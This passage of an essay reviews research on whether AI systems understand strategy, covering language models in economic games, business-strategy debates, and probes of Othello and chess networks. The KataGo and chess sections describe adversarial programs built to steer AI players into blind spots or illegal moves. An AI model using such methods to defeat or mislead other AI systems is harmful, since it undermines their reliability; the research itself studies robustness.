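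Refusing an offer now brought a model 40 points, and only a small version of DeepSeek's R1 set its cut-off correctly. It was the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, and it refused offers of 37 or less more than 95 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It had no such cut-off in the ordinary game, so the new rule had apparently prompted it to adopt the human cut-off. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both rules, including offers of 10 points.

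Bin Tareaf also had the models play a ten-round dilemma in which cooperation was dominant in every round. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, but it defected in 32 per cent of the final rounds. People who play the ordinary dilemma often defect at the end, when nobody can retaliate, but they would have no reason to in this version. The model reproduced the pattern even though the reason for it was gone, as the memory hypothesis predicts.

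These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so the results don't show how the best current models would do. However, they show that an average can hide the difference between calculating and reciting, since a model that refuses nearly everything will look as if it has responded to the 40 points.

Changes in presentation alone mattered less often. When Bin Tareaf presented the same information in another form, such as a table instead of a sentence, behaviour shifted significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Some of these shifts were large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Sobotka and colleagues found similarly mixed results within individual models. Renaming the actions hardly affected how well a model inferred its opponent's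 strategy, but the model remained biased towards certain letters.

Sensitivity to order is sometimes reasonable. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), two players had to pick the same option without communicating. Models succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when they could see the payoffs, but their success rate fell by 10.5 points on average when the order of the options was shuffled. Players who both see the same list can sensibly coordinate on its first item, just as two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Shuffling the list removes that cue. The models still did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

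Bin Tareaf had to correct a conclusion for a related reason. In one experiment, 24 copies of a model had to settle on a common name from a list of ten, as people had done in published studies. Copies of several models agreed immediately, which looked as if they were reciting the known result. But every copy had seen the names in the same order, and the agreement came partly from a shared tendency to choose the first one. When each copy got its own shuffled list, most models still reached agreement, but only after more rounds of interaction.

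### New games and games without a fixed answer

People have written about Harmony, so even a model that plays it correctly may have recognised it. Researchers can avoid this by inventing games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared people's and models' predictions of how 121 new games would turn out. The reasoning model o1 came closer to the theoretically correct values than the other language models, but was still some way off. A model that could only replay known games would have had little to base its predictions on, so o1's partial success counts against the strongest version of the memory hypothesis.

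Memory is also harder to rely on in games where a player should be unpredictable, because no single move is right. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) based one such game on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round both players secretly choose a horse they haven't yet used, and the faster horse wins a point.

A player who always runs the horses from fastest to slowest can lose six rounds out of seven. The opponent sends the slowest horse against the 7, then beats the 6 with a 7, the 5 with a 6, and so on. A player who chooses at random from the remaining horses can't be exploited. Whatever order the opponent uses, each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet each of the player's, so both players average 3.5 points.

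Language models are bad at producing random choices, so Yang supplied one in every round and the models only had to decide whether to use it. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, stuck to their own plans even after Yang told them that random play was the equilibrium. Three stronger models, including o4-mini, used the random choices much more once Yang told them this. Against the weaker models, the stronger ones stopped randomising and exploited their opponents' predictable play.

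Following a hint is weak evidence of understanding, since a model can obey it without seeing why it is right. Dropping the hint against a predictable opponent is better evidence, because random play is safe but wins nothing extra. However, Yang's measure counts how often a model took the supplied choice, so a model that randomised in its own way would look as if it had a fixed plan. Each pair of models also played only ten tournaments.

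In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) describe an open competition they held in another game of this kind, a version of Colonel Blotto. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. Every plan loses to some other plan, so success depends on guessing what the other entrants will do. More than 200 people entered in autumn 2025.

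The winning plan in the first two tournaments gave the states 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips. It put only 15 trips into four of the states, which left 85 for the other five. Against someone who spreads the trips evenly, with 11 or 12 to each state, it wins those five and loses the other four. Dagaev and colleagues found that the language models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped.

People took all of the top ten places both when a few language models joined and when models submitted as many plans as people did. If the two groups had been equally good, the second result would have had about a one in a thousand chance of happening. The real odds are less extreme, because the models' plans came from only a few systems and presumably resembled one another. The top ten is also weak evidence about the average entrant. The human entrants hardly changed their plans when the models joined,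 so they weren't adapting to their new opponents.

### Predicting a player and adapting to one

In 2024, researchers at IBM had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A child would soon notice and win nearly every round. Llama 2 could predict the next move almost perfectly, yet it went on choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

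Based on this result, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguished two kinds of theory of mind, a term that usually means the ability to work out what others believe, want or will do. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another player, which they measure by the share of correct predictions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that player, which they measure by regret, the points a player loses per round compared with the best response to the actual opponent.

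A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, random play averages 0 and always playing paper earns 1, so random play has a regret of 1. The last column below gives the regret each player would have had if it had acted on its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
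| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, such as correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. GPT-4 had the same problem when it kept choosing football, but here the opponent was even simpler. The older models' equal mix of moves happens to be the textbook equilibrium for rock, paper, scissors. Even the best opponent can't exploit a player who uses it, but that player gains nothing from a weak opponent's mistakes.

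The accurate predictions are also less impressive than they look. These models were first trained to predict likely words, and after fifty rounds in which the opponent played rock, "rock" is the likely next word. Further training for conversation tended to make the Llama 2 models predict slightly worse and play slightly better. Even when given the opponent's move in advance, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24, about three times that of the simple program, which had to learn the opponent's habit.

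The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting badly. It may have been repeating whatever had just won, which requires no prediction. That rule would fail against a tit-for-tat opponent, which copies the player's last move, because repeating a move would only tie. The model's regret against such an opponent did rise to 0.91, nearly as bad as random play. This explanation is a guess, but it shows why good results against one opponent are weak evidence of opponent modelling.

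Newer models seem to have more trouble forming a view of the opponent than using one. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins if both players choose the same place, and the hider wins otherwise. Some of the opponents were programs that keep an estimate of what the other player will do and revise it after every round. The researchers could read these estimates directly and compare them with a model's beliefs.

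GPT-5.4 looked at records of play and chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions. When the researchers told it the opponent's actual estimate, it did so in 52. Its own reports of that estimate were less accurate than always answering 50 per cent. Yet it could calculate the opponent's behaviour almost exactly when it had the program's rules. It therefore had the logic needed for the task but could not reliably recover the opponent's view from its moves. (The 52 correct moves don't require deep reasoning either, since a simple rule can turn the opponent's expectation into a good move.)

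Xie and colleagues also trained a model with rewards and then changed its opponent. Against a Win-Stay Lose-Shift program, it won 88 per cent of rounds as the seeker and 83 per cent as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, it won 41 and 33 per cent, less than the 50 per cent that a player would average by tossing a coin. The model had learned habits that worked against the first opponent but that a different kind of player could exploit.

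### The weak player that beat KataGo

The most famous failure against an unfamiliar opponent is that of KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. KataGo is not a language model, and it is far stronger at Go than any human. In Go, players place stones on a grid to enclose territory, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

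The second program played Go so badly that even amateurs could beat it. But it had learned to steer KataGo into positions where KataGo had a large ring of stones and failed to protect it until it was too late. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several leading Go programs without a computer's help.

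KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. This stopped the original attack, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that beat the updated KataGo. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a KataGo defender took turns to improve. The search figures below measure how much KataGo looked ahead before each move.

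| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence, against a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same version, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

Tseng and colleagues then trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too, so the original network design probably didn't cause the weakness. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that would expose its mistake. The repairs had made attacks harder, but none had removed the weakness as of May 2024, the date of the newest KataGo network they tested.

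One reading is that KataGo lacks a concept that amateurs have. A person who understands why a ring of stones can be captured will see the danger whatever the ring's size or shape. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training, then lost to slightly different ones. Although it never learned from text about Go, this is how we would expect a system to fail if it relied on memorized answers and met a position that looked different but followed the same logic.

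The other reading is that KataGo has a local blind spot, like those human experts have. Ring positions are rare in normal play, and KataGo judges ordinary positions better than professionals do. No grandmaster has faced an opponent who could practise against an unchanging copy of his mind, but such an opponent would probably find a blind spot too.

The failed repairs favour the first reading, at least for this part of the game. An expert who loses to a trick can usually recognise variations of it after seeing it once or twice. KataGo saw a great many examples and still didn't generalise well. But a player can lack one concept, and so misjudge rings, and still have reliable knowledge of territory, timing and sacrifice. The losses therefore show that KataGo's understanding of Go, if it has any, has a gap that its results against people had never revealed.

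## What strategy requires beyond a game

The rules of Go gave KataGo its goal, the board, the legal moves, an opponent and a way to count the score. In nearly all the other games too, someone had settled these things before the machine began to play. Scholars of war and business object that settling them is most of a strategist's job. A government at war has to decide what it wants, find out what it can do, notice who else might join in, and choose how to tell whether it is winning. A machine could therefore be unbeatable at games but unable to do strategy outside them.

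This objection mixes an empirical claim with a conceptual one. The empirical claim is that machines can't do the rest of the job, or do it badly. The conceptual claim is that even if a machine did the whole job, its work would not count as strategy. Results can refute only the first, so defenders of the second must give a reason that doesn't also disqualify most human strategists.

Some definitions of strategy are hard to reconcile with the conceptual claim. The economist Eric Van den Steen defines a strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices", and Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, applies this definition to machines. Suppose a firm has to choose a market and a production method. Each choice that is right on its own is worth 2, and two choices that suit each other are worth another 5. If the mass market and small-batch production are the best choices separately,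 a firm that makes both earns only 4, because they clash. If the firm instead announces that it will sell luxury goods, it gives up 2, but the factory manager can then choose small-batch production knowing that it fits, for a total of 7.

By this definition, a machine does strategy if its announcements guide other people's choices well, whatever goes on inside it. But Gans's model starts from a list of the decisions the firm faces, and someone has to draw up that list. Gans also assumes that AI does better where data are plentiful and people do better in new or ambiguous situations, but does not test this.

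### Prediction and judgment in war

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easy, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. They doubt that armies at war will reliably have either. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out how best to act in line with one's goals and values.

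A commander who learns that an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success doesn't yet know whether to attack. If success gains 10 and failure loses 10, attacking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If failure loses 20, attacking is worth −2. In general, attacking makes sense if the chance of success is above *L*/(*W* + *L*), where *W* is the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure. A prediction can give the commander the chance of success, but setting *W* and *L* takes judgment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table gives the player the equivalent of *W* and *L*, so a model that plays the game well has shown no judgment in this sense.

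Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about statistical prediction before chatbots became common. A language model can also discuss what is worth having. When GPT-5.2 gave up territory in Payne's open-ended games, it was apparently weighing land against nuclear war in a way that the scoring rules did not require.

Whether a model weighs outcomes as a sensible government would is an empirical question, separate from whether it should have the authority to decide. That authority has little bearing on whether the model understands strategy, since a staff officer can understand exactly what a war is worth to the country and still have no right to start it. Officers also get their war aims from a government, and their work still counts as strategy, so working towards someone else's goal doesn't disqualify a model either.

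Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argued in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023) that command requires abduction, which means inferring the best explanation of a few puzzling facts. A commander who sees the enemy abandon a bridge, for instance, has to guess whether they are retreating, short of fuel or setting a trap. Machine learning works by induction, which generalises from many examples, and Hunter and Bowen held that no amount of data or computing power will make it capable of abduction.

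This argument conflates how a system learned with what it can do afterwards. A system trained by generalising from examples might explain new cases well, and only tests can show whether it does. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a 2026 paper sceptical about AI in strategy, reports that models' scores on a test of explaining everyday observations rose from about 45 per cent in 2020 to about 72 per cent in 2025, compared with 96 per cent for people. These figures need some caution, because the paper also lists "GPT-4.2" among the leading models of 2025, and OpenAI is not known to have released a model with that name. If they are roughly right, a gap that Hunter and Bowen considered permanent halved in five years. However, everyday observations are much easier to explain than the actions of an enemy who is trying to mislead you.

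### How Payne's view changed

Payne has long thought that strategy is mostly about minds. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (2018), he argued that nuclear weapons were less revolutionary than AI because they left the psychological essence of strategy unchanged. In *Will machines make strategy?*, a later essay for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas, he wrote that people read one another through instinctive empathy as well as conscious reflection, and that their emotions and bodies shape what things mean to them. He wrote that machines have neither emotions nor bodies, and he was sure that they were not conscious.

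But Payne had also asked a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data ended in the summer of 2021, before the invasion in February 2022. Nine times out of ten, it rated an invasion "likely", which means a probability of roughly 60 to 79 per cent on the British intelligence scale he had given it. Its responses cited Vladimir Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and disagreed with parts of a psychological portrait by the Russia analyst Fiona Hill. Payne concluded that the model had captured "an echo of human reasoning and insight", and that people were no longer the only strategic intelligence.

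Payne's 2026 claim that models had a rich theory of mind and "credible metacognitive self-awareness" was consistent with his earlier position. He had already accepted that a machine without feelings could have insight into other minds, so he never made emotion a condition of strategic understanding. But he now thought the machines could do more. In the essay he still suspected that language models lacked something important, perhaps a deeper kind of mind-reading. By 2026 he was treating them as strategic actors in their own right, and he saw their lack of human emotion as a reason to expect them to act differently from people.

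One correct forecast about Ukraine is very weak evidence, since a forecaster who called every invasion likely would also have got it right, and repeating the question ten times tests only consistency. The newer nuclear games produced hundreds of forecasts that Payne could score. But they gave the models a ladder of options and a measure of victory, so they didn't test whether the models could find the options and choose the measure themselves, which some would call the hard part.

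### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a lunch at Bell Labs in 1943, where Turing told Shannon that he wasn't interested in building a powerful brain, only a mediocre one like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. Turing's machine would take in facts about prices and stocks and answer the question "Do I buy or sell?" Many scholars of business strategy would say that whoever thought of that question had already done the strategist's work.

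In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) give the fullest version of this view. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people form theories about cause and effect, then act to produce new data. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin had no faith in flying machines either. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew, a rival's machine failed in front of a crowd, and The New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

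The Wrights still believed flight was possible. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, built a wind tunnel, and found that earlier figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the available data a "data-belief asymmetry", and think that new knowledge depends on such beliefs. A system that fits its beliefs to the data would have rejected flight, as LeConte did.

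A strategist can pay for a wind tunnel without believing in flight. Suppose an investor in 1900 thinks flight has one chance in a thousand, and that success would be worth 10,000 times the cost of the experiments. On average, the experiments are worth ten times their cost, so even a forecaster who expects failure can recommend them, provided someone has thought of them. The Wright brothers stood out because they did better experiments, which are a way of learning from data. Their confidence against the evidence didn't set them apart, since Otto Lilienthal, who died testing a glider in 1896, had it too.

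Felin and Holweg also make the empirical claims that a language model does not reason and can't solve new problems. As general statements, these are false now that AI systems have proved mathematical statements that people had tried and failed to prove. But proofs don't require physical experiments, such as wind tunnel tests, so they don't refute the claim about choosing experiments in the world.

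Felin returned to the argument in the debate that Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) published as *Can AI Do Strategy?* He asks how a language model trained on everything written by 1633 would have assessed Galileo's claims, and answers that it would have rejected them. Researchers in Zurich have since trained models only on text from before dates such as 1913, and Felin reports that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time. The models, called Ranke-4B, have only 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their failure to theorise is weak evidence about larger models that have also been trained to reason.

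A study of venture capitalists gives Felin better support. Investors who adopted machine-learning tools put more money into start-ups that resembled past successes and less into the unusual ones that occasionally earn very large returns. But the tools were statistical predictors, and investors who use such tools to look for familiar companies can be expected to find them.

Karim Lakhani replies in the same debate that most strategy recombines what people already know, and that even the Wrights built on thirty years of research by others. Felin says that strategy is forward-looking "by definition". That definition preserves the conceptual claim only by excluding recombination, which would mean that most executives don't do strategy.

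*Mean Articulation Machines* uses the iPhone as an example of a strategy that a language model could not have produced. Apple left out the keyboard, the stylus and support for the fast 3G network, sealed in the battery, used a glass screen, and ran a slimmed-down desktop operating system. Each choice went against what the industry believed in 2006. The paper argues that a language model would have proposed a slightly better BlackBerry, because it favours what appears most often in its training text.

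If a model picked each of these five features one time in ten, independently, it would pick all five together once in 100,000 attempts. But the features were not independent. For example, 3G chips used a lot of power and space, which matters more in a thin phone whose owner can't swap the battery. As Felin would say, someone with a theory of the phone would have found several of these choices together. A machine that worked out what each choice implied for the others would have found them too. BlackBerry's leaders dismissed the iPhone and the head of Microsoft laughed at it, so failing to think of the iPhone hardly shows that someone doesn't understand strategy.

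The paper concludes that language models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs". The mathematical proofs are breakthroughs by any ordinary standard. A defender could exclude most proofs by counting only work that overturns what experts believe, as relativity did, but the claim would then be much narrower. For strategy, the paper calls the evidence on its hardest tasks "unambiguous" but acknowledges that no benchmark exists for truly novel ideas. Its "never" therefore comes from the argument about architecture, which leaves out the training that models receive after learning to predict text.

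### Forecasting ventures and running a battery company

Csaszar and colleagues ran the strongest experiment on the other side, using 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had started after the models' training data ended and were still raising money, so no model could have read the outcome. The models compared every project with every other in both orders (30 × 29 = 870 comparisons) and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

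The people's rankings had correlations of between 0.04 and 0.45 with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing averages 0. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human. Combining people's forecasts with the models' did not beat the best model alone. With only 30 projects, Gemini's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87, and picking the best of many models after the fact overstates its performance. But luck is unlikely to explain why several models beat every human evaluator.

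These results contradict Felin's claim that a language model "can say nothing useful about the future" beyond summarising how people talk about it. He and Holweg do allow that AI predicts well in predictable situations, but the managers found these outcomes very hard to predict. Calling the outcomes predictable because a model predicted them would make their claim impossible to test.

The tournament still tests only prediction. The researchers chose the projects, the question and the measure of success, much as someone else would have given Turing's machine its question. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024), a language model came closer to making strategy by writing business plans. Judges rated its plans 0.14 standard deviations above the entrepreneurs' own, a small difference that would put the model's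 plan ahead in about 54 per cent of random pairings. Nobody tested whether the plans would have worked.

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models run a company in a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The company gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from an established kind of battery and the rest from a new kind. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between the two. The score combines total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

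OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest. It and several other models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the average score of 249 MBA students. Later and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. They made high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one.

Allen and McDonald disguised the names in the simulation so that models would not recognise it, but they couldn't disguise the plot. One of the simulation's designers, Clayton Christensen, was famous for arguing that successful companies fail by neglecting new technologies, and that argument must have appeared many times in any recent model's training data. A model that recited it would have done well, so the newer models' failure doesn't look like recitation. It may not be a failure of reasoning either, because owners who wanted cash within the eight periods might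 have preferred the newer models' choices. Weighing profit now against growth later requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, and the researchers made that judgment when they designed the score.

| What someone has to settle | Prisoner's dilemma tournament | Kickstarter forecasts | Battery simulation | Real war or business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Score points | Predict the money raised | Balance profit and growth | Leaders choose it, and often disagree |
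| Options | Two moves | Two projects at a time | Budgets and prices | Nobody has a full list |
| Other players | The other entrants | Backers | Simulated customers and rivals | Some may not have appeared yet |
| Measure of success | Points | Money raised | A score with three parts | People may dispute it for decades |

### Who frames the problem

Mari Sako, another contributor to the debate, thinks the limit lies in deciding what the problem is. Strategists have to do this first, but an exam doesn't test it because the questions are already given. Sako calls a task hard to learn if no simple rule connects an action with a good result, and thinks many strategic tasks are like this.

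In a field experiment that Lakhani describes, consultants who used GPT-4 did 40 per cent better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20 per cent worse on tasks outside them. Framing matters in practice because someone has to recognise which kind of task it is, and the consultants evidently often didn't.

Some evidence suggests that models can do part of this work. League and Dawson's AI players could set their own aims and write their own moves. In Diplomacy, the rules defined victory, but o3 had to decide for itself whom to befriend and when to betray them. Both settings were far less open than a real firm or war, but they provide evidence against the claim that a model can act only when someone gives it a goal and a list of moves.

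Jessica Hullman gives a different reason for keeping people involved. She says a firm works out its goals as it goes along, so people have to check at each step that the strategy still reflects what they want. They would need to check even if the machine understood strategy perfectly, because the goals belong to the firm. Sako similarly separates whether AI can do strategy from whether it should.

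Csaszar responds to the sceptics by proposing to make strategy checkable. Machines learned chess because every game ends in a clear result, and he wants researchers to build strategy tests with similarly clear results, such as predicting how a product launch will turn out. The special issue's introductory essay, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

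The more clearly a task can be scored, the more it resembles a game, because someone has to fix the question and the measure first. A test of framing would have to leave more open. Researchers could give a model and several experienced managers the same company's records from a few years ago, without naming a problem, and ask each what the company should worry about. They would have to hide the company's identity and use events that the model hadn't read about. Even then, later events would show only whether the worry was justified, and a good strategist sometimes prevents the problem they were worried about.

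## What is found inside systems that play well

Board games at least have a clear result, and when the player is a neural network, researchers can study what happens inside it as well as its moves. This matters to anyone persuaded by Block's lookup machine, because Block cares how a player produces its moves. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it produced them because they wrote the program, but a neural network's method comes from training and is spread over millions or billions of numbers.

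Each stage of a network's calculation, called a layer, turns its input into a long list of numbers, its activity. Researchers record the activity for many positions and train a small separate program, a probe, to work out the board from the activity alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes scores for "empty", "black" and "white" for each square and picks the highest. It computes each score by multiplying the numbers in the activity by a fixed set of weights, different for each score, and adding up the results. If the probe is right about positions it wasn't trained on, the activity contains information about the board.

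The network may not use that information, though. A list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from a network that merely stored the moves. Researchers therefore also change the network's activity so that the probe reads a different board, leave the list of moves as it was, and check whether the network's next move fits the changed board. If it does, the network was using the information the probe had read.

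### The Othello experiments

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. It nearly always chose legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from its training data. That opening accounted for a quarter of all possible games, and the model can't have been looking those games up. The researchers also trained probes, which are small models, to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity.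 Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, although linear probes did badly. When the researchers edited the activity to change one disc, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) repeats Li's comparison with a crow that hears two players call out their Othello moves and starts calling legal moves itself. The players find seeds on its perch laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which suggests that the layout was not a coincidence.

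A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. The difference in labels probably explains why earlier linear probes had failed. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move, and a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, can't express that either-or condition. Editing the model's internal board also became simpler, because the researchers could turn an enemy disc into the player's own by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at every layer.

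Some of the early probe scores were less impressive than they looked. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculates a baseline: remembering who placed a disc on each square, and ignoring every flip, gets about 80 per cent of squares right. A linear probe for black and white gets only about 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network works out the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gets nearly 99 per cent, which closes about 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe for black and white gets 89 per cent, which closes about 45 per cent of the gap. The evidence that the network tracks the board is therefore strongest for "mine" and "yours", as Garg concludes, but there is some support for black and white too.

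Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained larger and newer models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these models developed strikingly similar internal representations of the board, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one small network. It is weaker evidence of what a general-purpose language model does when asked to play, because Yuan and Søgaard trained their models specifically on Othello. Tests of general models tend to be more direct. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes one that gives a model a list of chess moves and asks for the final position. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the board when asked, but as GPT-4's football games showed, a model can answer a question correctly and then not use the answer.

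Othello-GPT is also limited as evidence about strategy because its main version wasn't trained to win. It learned from games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal. Li and colleagues trained another version on expert games and measured which squares most affected each prediction in both versions. In the random-game version, these were the squares that made the move legal, while in the expert-game version distant squares mattered too, as they would to a player thinking about the whole position. This may be a sign of strategic thinking, but a model that only copied expert moves would also need to use whatever information experts use.

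### Boards made of narrow rules

In 2024 Adam Karvonen and three other researchers wrote that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics". According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary of the findings, one rule, for example, updates particular squares only if someone plays A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares late on, when moves there are more often legal. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves.

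These findings are compatible with the editing experiments, because many narrow rules can together produce a fairly accurate representation of the board, which the network then uses. But the findings cast doubt on whether the network has a single coherent picture of the game that it could use for anything else.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn a new task. They assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network further on a small number of examples, and looked at its answers for other games. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give the same answer for all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) scored 0.70, and a transformer that had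 not first been trained on Othello scored 0.71. The other four types of network they tried did better with Othello training than without it, but none came near a perfect score.

The researchers also trained a network to draw the board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. In their words, it was recovering "enough of" the board to find legal moves. This makes sense given its training, because two boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for predicting legal moves, even if one is winning and the other lost. A network trained to win would have to tell such boards apart, so the Othello results can't show how coherent its picture of the board would be.

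Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme case in a network that predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers followed no sensible law of gravity, and the implied law changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. One of these laws made the force depend on the mass of one body and not on distance. The network had predicted the paths well by using something that worked only for that kind of prediction.

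Their method also has a limit. A network might use a board to choose moves but fail to use it for a new task after a little extra training, much as a person may follow a route every day but be unable to sketch a map of it. The editing experiments test whether the network uses the board for the task it learned, while the new tasks test whether it can use that board for anything else. Someone who thinks understanding has to be flexible will care more about the new tasks.

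### Chess models that break the rules

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves. The models with the most training data chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. At the lower rate, a model will make at least one illegal move in about one in six runs of 70 moves.

The researchers then had a program play White against each model, always choosing the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. It drew one in 97 per cent of 1,000 games against a model trained on ten million random games, but in fewer than 40 per cent against a model trained on 16 million human games. When each game began with 60 random legal moves, the second figure rose to 86 per cent. The model trained on human games had apparently learned the sorts of positions that people reach better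 than it had learned the rules. Many of the 24 models also became very unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training, although the number of earlier moves shouldn't matter to a player who works from the board.

The researchers call a model sound if it never chooses an illegal move, and none of the models was sound. This is a strict standard, which most people would quickly fail if they had to play from a spoken list of moves. One version of the attacking program was designed to confuse the probe that read the board from the model's activity. When it got the model trained on human games to choose an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about four times in five. In those cases, the model chose the move even though its activity encoded a board that ruled it out.

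Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board has no causal role in the next move. That goes further than their evidence, because they read the board from the last layer, when the network may already have finished using it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) suggests that several layers may build and use the Othello board together, so controlling it may require edits at more than one layer. Balogh and Jelasity's results do show that a successful probe is not enough to establish that a model uses the board to choose its moves.

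### Looking ahead in Leela

Strategy requires some view of what will happen next, as well as tracking the current position. The best-known evidence of such a view inside a system comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. Leela normally searches through possible moves, as Deep Blue did. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched the search off and studied the network that suggests moves. The network rates every legal move in a position in a single pass, and it still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

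In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should have information about h4 before any piece moves there.

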